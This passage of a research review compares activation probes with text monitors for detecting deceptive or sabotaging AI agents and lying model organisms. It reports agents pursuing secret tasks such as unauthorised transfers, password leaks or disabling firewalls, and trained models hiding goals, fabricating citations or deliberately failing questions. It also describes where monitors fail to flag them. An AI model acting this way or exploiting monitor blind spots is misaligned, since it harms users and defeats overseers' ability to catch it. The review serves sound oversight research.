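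Each agent in the experiment received either an explanation or a tool's output, never both. The results therefore don't show what a tool adds to a truthful explanation, so they don't quite measure the quantity in the formula. The experiment compares separate detectors, which is the approach Hewitt and colleagues wanted to replace.

Researchers often read a deception probe after asking the model a follow-up question. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask "Did you respond truthfully?", insert "Yes" or "No" as the answer, and compare the probe's scores for the two. They also compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. This simpler method requires no activations, and on their hidden-goal models it matched the median AUROC of their most elaborate probe. If only the white-box monitor benefits from the follow-up question, its measured advantage combines the value of the activations with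 the value of asking. To separate the two, researchers could ask the question in both conditions and give the text monitor the model's own answer, with its probabilities where available.

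## Experiments since 2025 on what probes add

Since the 2025 study, most researchers testing deception probes have compared a probe directly with a text monitor, which doesn't measure how much the probe adds to the monitor. Gao measured how much activations add to a text-based detector, but for targets other than deception.

### Sabotage by AI agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on a set of labelled transcripts called FIBS. About three quarters of these consist of a conversation from an existing dataset, an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. The simplest probe averages linear probes from six layers. A covariance probe also uses how activations vary together across tokens, and a transformer probe is a small neural network that compares activations across tokens and layers.

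The experiments tested these probes on agents built from three large open-weight models: Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. The first test used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena. In one, a user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the agent also tries to send $5,000 to an outside account. The second test, BashArena, has 628 programming and system-administration tasks, with secret tasks such as leaking passwords or disabling a firewall. The detectors score each step separately, and every step from the first act of sabotage onwards counts as positive, including any harmless later steps.

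The text monitors read only the user's request and the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. None of them received a probe score, so the experiment compared the probes directly with the text monitors. The best probe led in AUROC by only 0.01 on SHADE-Arena and 0.004 on BashArena.

The gap is much wider at a fixed threshold. The table compares the covariance probe with Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same BashArena steps, with recall measured at 1% false positives.

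| Agent | Haiku 5.5 AUROC | Probe AUROC | Haiku 5.5 recall | Probe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |

On Qwen3.5-397B, the probe's AUROC was 0.004 higher than the monitor's, and its recall was 38 percentage points higher. With Kimi K3 as the monitor for the same agent, the probe's recall was 25 to 28 points higher across the two tests.

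Some monitors did badly at a 1% false positive rate because their scores were too coarse. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the maximum score of 100 to many honest steps, and the researchers also assigned 100 whenever its provider blocked a request. Together, these cases made up between 4.6% and 11.9% of the honest BashArena steps, so no threshold could flag just 1% of them. When Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored its own runs, 1.03% of the honest steps scored 100, just over the limit, so its recall was zero. A probe score could help rank the steps that a monitor has graded 100, but Hollinsworth and colleagues report no test of this.

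Allowing more false positives can reverse the result. With Nemotron-3 Ultra as the agent on SHADE-Arena, the best probe caught 45.6% of positive steps at 1% false positives, while Haiku 5.5 had no usable threshold. At 5%, Haiku 5.5 caught 88.9% and the best probe 78.9%. With Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol narrowly beat the best probe even at 1%, 65.1% to 64.5%. These are exceptions to the paper's summary that the probes outperformed every text monitor restricted to actions.

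The researchers set every threshold on the test's own honest steps, so either kind of detector could do worse in a real deployment. The comparison on Kimi K3 is also uneven, because this model's chat format keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation and the probe's activations came partly from text that the monitors couldn't read. For the other two agents, the researchers removed the reasoning before applying the probe.

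Agents also differ in how much their visible output reveals. Hollinsworth and colleagues searched the agents' visible text and commands on BashArena for phrases such as "side task" or "penetration test". Depending on the secret task, they found such phrases in 125 to 423 of Qwen3.5-397B's 628 runs, but in only 8 to 24 of Kimi K3's. The probe's lead over Haiku 5.5 was largest on Kimi K3, as expected if probes add most where the text reveals least. This is weak evidence, because there were only three agents and only the probe had access to Kimi K3's reasoning.

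### Lies that the transcript leaves open

Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies that a model has been trained to tell. The prompted lies came from 31 open-weight models told to answer trivia questions either honestly or with lies, and the trained lies came from the researchers' 13 model organisms. They tested the Apollo probe, a "Did-You-Lie" probe that reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied, and a classifier that uses the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives medians, and those for prompted lies come from the models on which the organisms were built.

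| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A GPT-5.5 Pro judge that read the models' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But the test favoured the judge, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the lies. The judge also never saw the probe scores, so the test compared it with the probes and did not measure what they would add to its accuracy.

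The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues also gave ordinary models the instructions behind the organisms that secretly assume the user's gender. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still close to chance on these prompted models, so training can't fully explain its failure. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on them, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained organisms.

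An earlier benchmark, *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), tested detectors on both prompted and trained lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo-style probes and probability-based classifiers had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of the organisms made by Cooney and colleagues, and added the Bird Labs model. They removed the reasoning, added their follow-up question, and used the transformer probe to separate lies about a model's own goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have. The table compares the probe's recall at 2% false positives with that of self-report, which uses the model's own answer probabilities.

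| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe recall | Self-report recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Overpraises Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
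| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

The probe's AUROC is between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. Its median of 0.908 is almost the same as self-report's 0.913, but the two methods differ greatly on individual models. The probe caught six times as many of the lies about overpraising researchers as self-report did, while self-report was much better on both gender models. Because the methods fail on different models, a monitor that used both might beat either one, but the study doesn't test this.

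For the maths model, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model getting a maths question wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model doesn't necessarily represent its hidden goal when someone simply asks about it. However, a text monitor could also use the wrong answer, so the higher AUROC is weaker evidence of what activations add.

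They also compared their transformer probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared organisms and reported median AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.75, respectively. They left the models' reasoning in the conversation for this comparison. The hidden goal appears in that reasoning, so the probe may have responded to something a judge could have read. Their single-layer linear probes, trained on the same data, had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers, so much of the improvement probably came from using a more complex probe.

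The probes had a clearer advantage over self-report on political censorship. All of them reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, whereas self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and was perfect on Kimi K3. These were easy cases, because the researchers kept only answers that their grader considered clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, and discarded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The honest examples for each model came from only 2 to 22 questions.

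Thresholds set in advance worked better here than for Cooney and colleagues. For the test that pressures a model to change a multiple-choice answer, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold to allow 5% false positives on honest FIBS examples. On the larger models, the transformer probe flagged 53% to 97% of lies and at most 7% of honest answers. But on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token, the transformer and covariance probes flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers.

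*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a boost because it tests whether tools help an AI agent audit another model. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it as a case where white-box methods showed no boost. Even a good detector may not help an agent that doesn't know when to use it or how much to trust it.

### Better probes

A small boost over black-box detection may reflect a poor probe, because a probe's performance depends heavily on how researchers train it. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. Layer explained 2.7%, although they tried only three layers, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

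They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, plus seven control pairs. Choosing the best of these pairs for each of ten test sets raised AUROC by 0.108 on average. On one part of MASK, a pair about lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.697. On a test set where the default pair already scored 0.984, the gain was only 0.001.

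The average is probably optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each test using that test's own results. The best of many pairs will usually beat the default partly by luck. An operator who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect also can't choose this way. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data from this work on their own prompted lies, and median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

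Natarajan and colleagues had no text monitor, so they did not measure how much probes add to one or how the two compare. Their results still matter for the 2025 study, which tested existing probes. If the default instructions were a poor match for that study's test cases, better-matched instructions might have produced larger gains.

They conclude that developers should build specialised probes for the threats that worry them most. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead use one broad training set for sabotage, censorship and hidden goals. Increasing the set from 39,000 to about 153,000 examples improved every probe they tested on the three largest agents, but usually by less than 0.03 AUROC, and some of the gains could be due to chance. For a given number of examples, drawing them from more of the 28 families in FIBS helped little. The type of probe mattered most on Kimi K3, where the averaged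 linear probes reached 0.89 on SHADE-Arena and the covariance and transformer probes reached 0.98. A weak result from a linear probe therefore doesn't rule out a larger gain from a more complex one.

### Boosts measured outside deception

In each of four settings, Gao built one detector from text and another from activations, then combined their scores. The combined score's gain over the text detector is a boost, although these detectors are trained classifiers, not prompted language models. The table gives recall at a threshold set before the test and meant to allow at most 5% false alarms.

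| What the detector predicts | Text AUROC | Combined AUROC | Text recall | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.957 | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

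The first setting uses data from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). Adding activations to the text detector raised recall by 26.5 points (95% interval 15.3 to 42.7). But the text detector used only the wording of the request, and a language model might have detected many of the requests it missed. For refusals, the text detector also used three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and activations still added 10.6 points (7.5 to 13.9). On requests that didn't appear in the training data, the gain was 8.3 points.

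Both gains shrank when more false alarms were allowed. At a 10% false-alarm limit, activations added 7.6 points for high-stakes requests, with an interval that included zero, and 4.1 points for refusals. Activations can therefore help an operator with a tight limit on false alarms much more than one who can investigate more of them.

In the third setting, AgentDojo, an attacker hides an instruction in the result of a tool call, and the detector predicts whether the agent will carry it out. Activations gave no gain. Combining the scores raised AUROC slightly but reduced the number of cases caught from two of 38 to one. A different activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught none.

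That last result looks contradictory, but the two figures count different things. The AUROC ranks individual attempts, while each of the 38 cases covers up to ten attempts at the same task, and a single alarm on a safe attempt counts as a false alarm for the whole case. If each safe attempt has probability p of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one alarm in n attempts is

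1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a case with 10 independent attempts has a 40% chance of at least one. Keeping false alarms per case below 5% therefore requires a much higher threshold than one chosen for single attempts, and no unsafe attempt in this experiment scored above it. The sample fell just short of the 40 cases Gao had set as a minimum, so the zero recall is better evidence of the mismatch between per-attempt and per-case thresholds than of the monitor's true recall.

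The same arithmetic applies to long agent runs, whether they are monitored by a probe or a text monitor. The honest runs that Hollinsworth and colleagues used with Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 1% of steps, they would affect about 27% of the honest SHADE-Arena runs and 54% of the honest BashArena runs. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower these figures, but a rate of 1% per step could still mean a lot of reviewing.

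An operator also needs enough honest examples to set a threshold. Suppose there are m independent honest cases and the threshold is the highest score among them. The probability that more than a share α of future honest cases will exceed it is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this below 5%, one needs

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

Setting a threshold with a 5% false-alarm limit requires at least 59 cases, and a 1% limit requires 299. The web-agent setting had only 23, so Gao set no threshold there. Even with enough cases, a threshold may exceed its limit because new cases may differ from those used to set it. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% for the main activation monitor and 20% for the combined one.

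### Cost

Probes need much less computation than text monitors. In a timing test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Gao found that recording activations from one layer added no measurable delay to a single request and 0.067% to a batch of eight. The test didn't include running the probe itself, but the transformer probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used on Qwen3.5-397B has only about 7 million parameters. Their method also requires the agent's model to process a short question and two possible answers after each step. A text monitor has to read the transcript and write out its reasoning. To save money, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the separate monitors on only about a quarter of the BashArena steps, while their probes scored every step.

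An operator could run a probe on every step and send only the flagged steps to a text monitor. Gao also suggests this arrangement for probes that need little compute. On SHADE-Arena with Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe caught 93.6% of positive steps while flagging 5% of honest ones. The text monitor would have far fewer steps to read, but it could not catch the 6.4% of positive steps that the probe missed.
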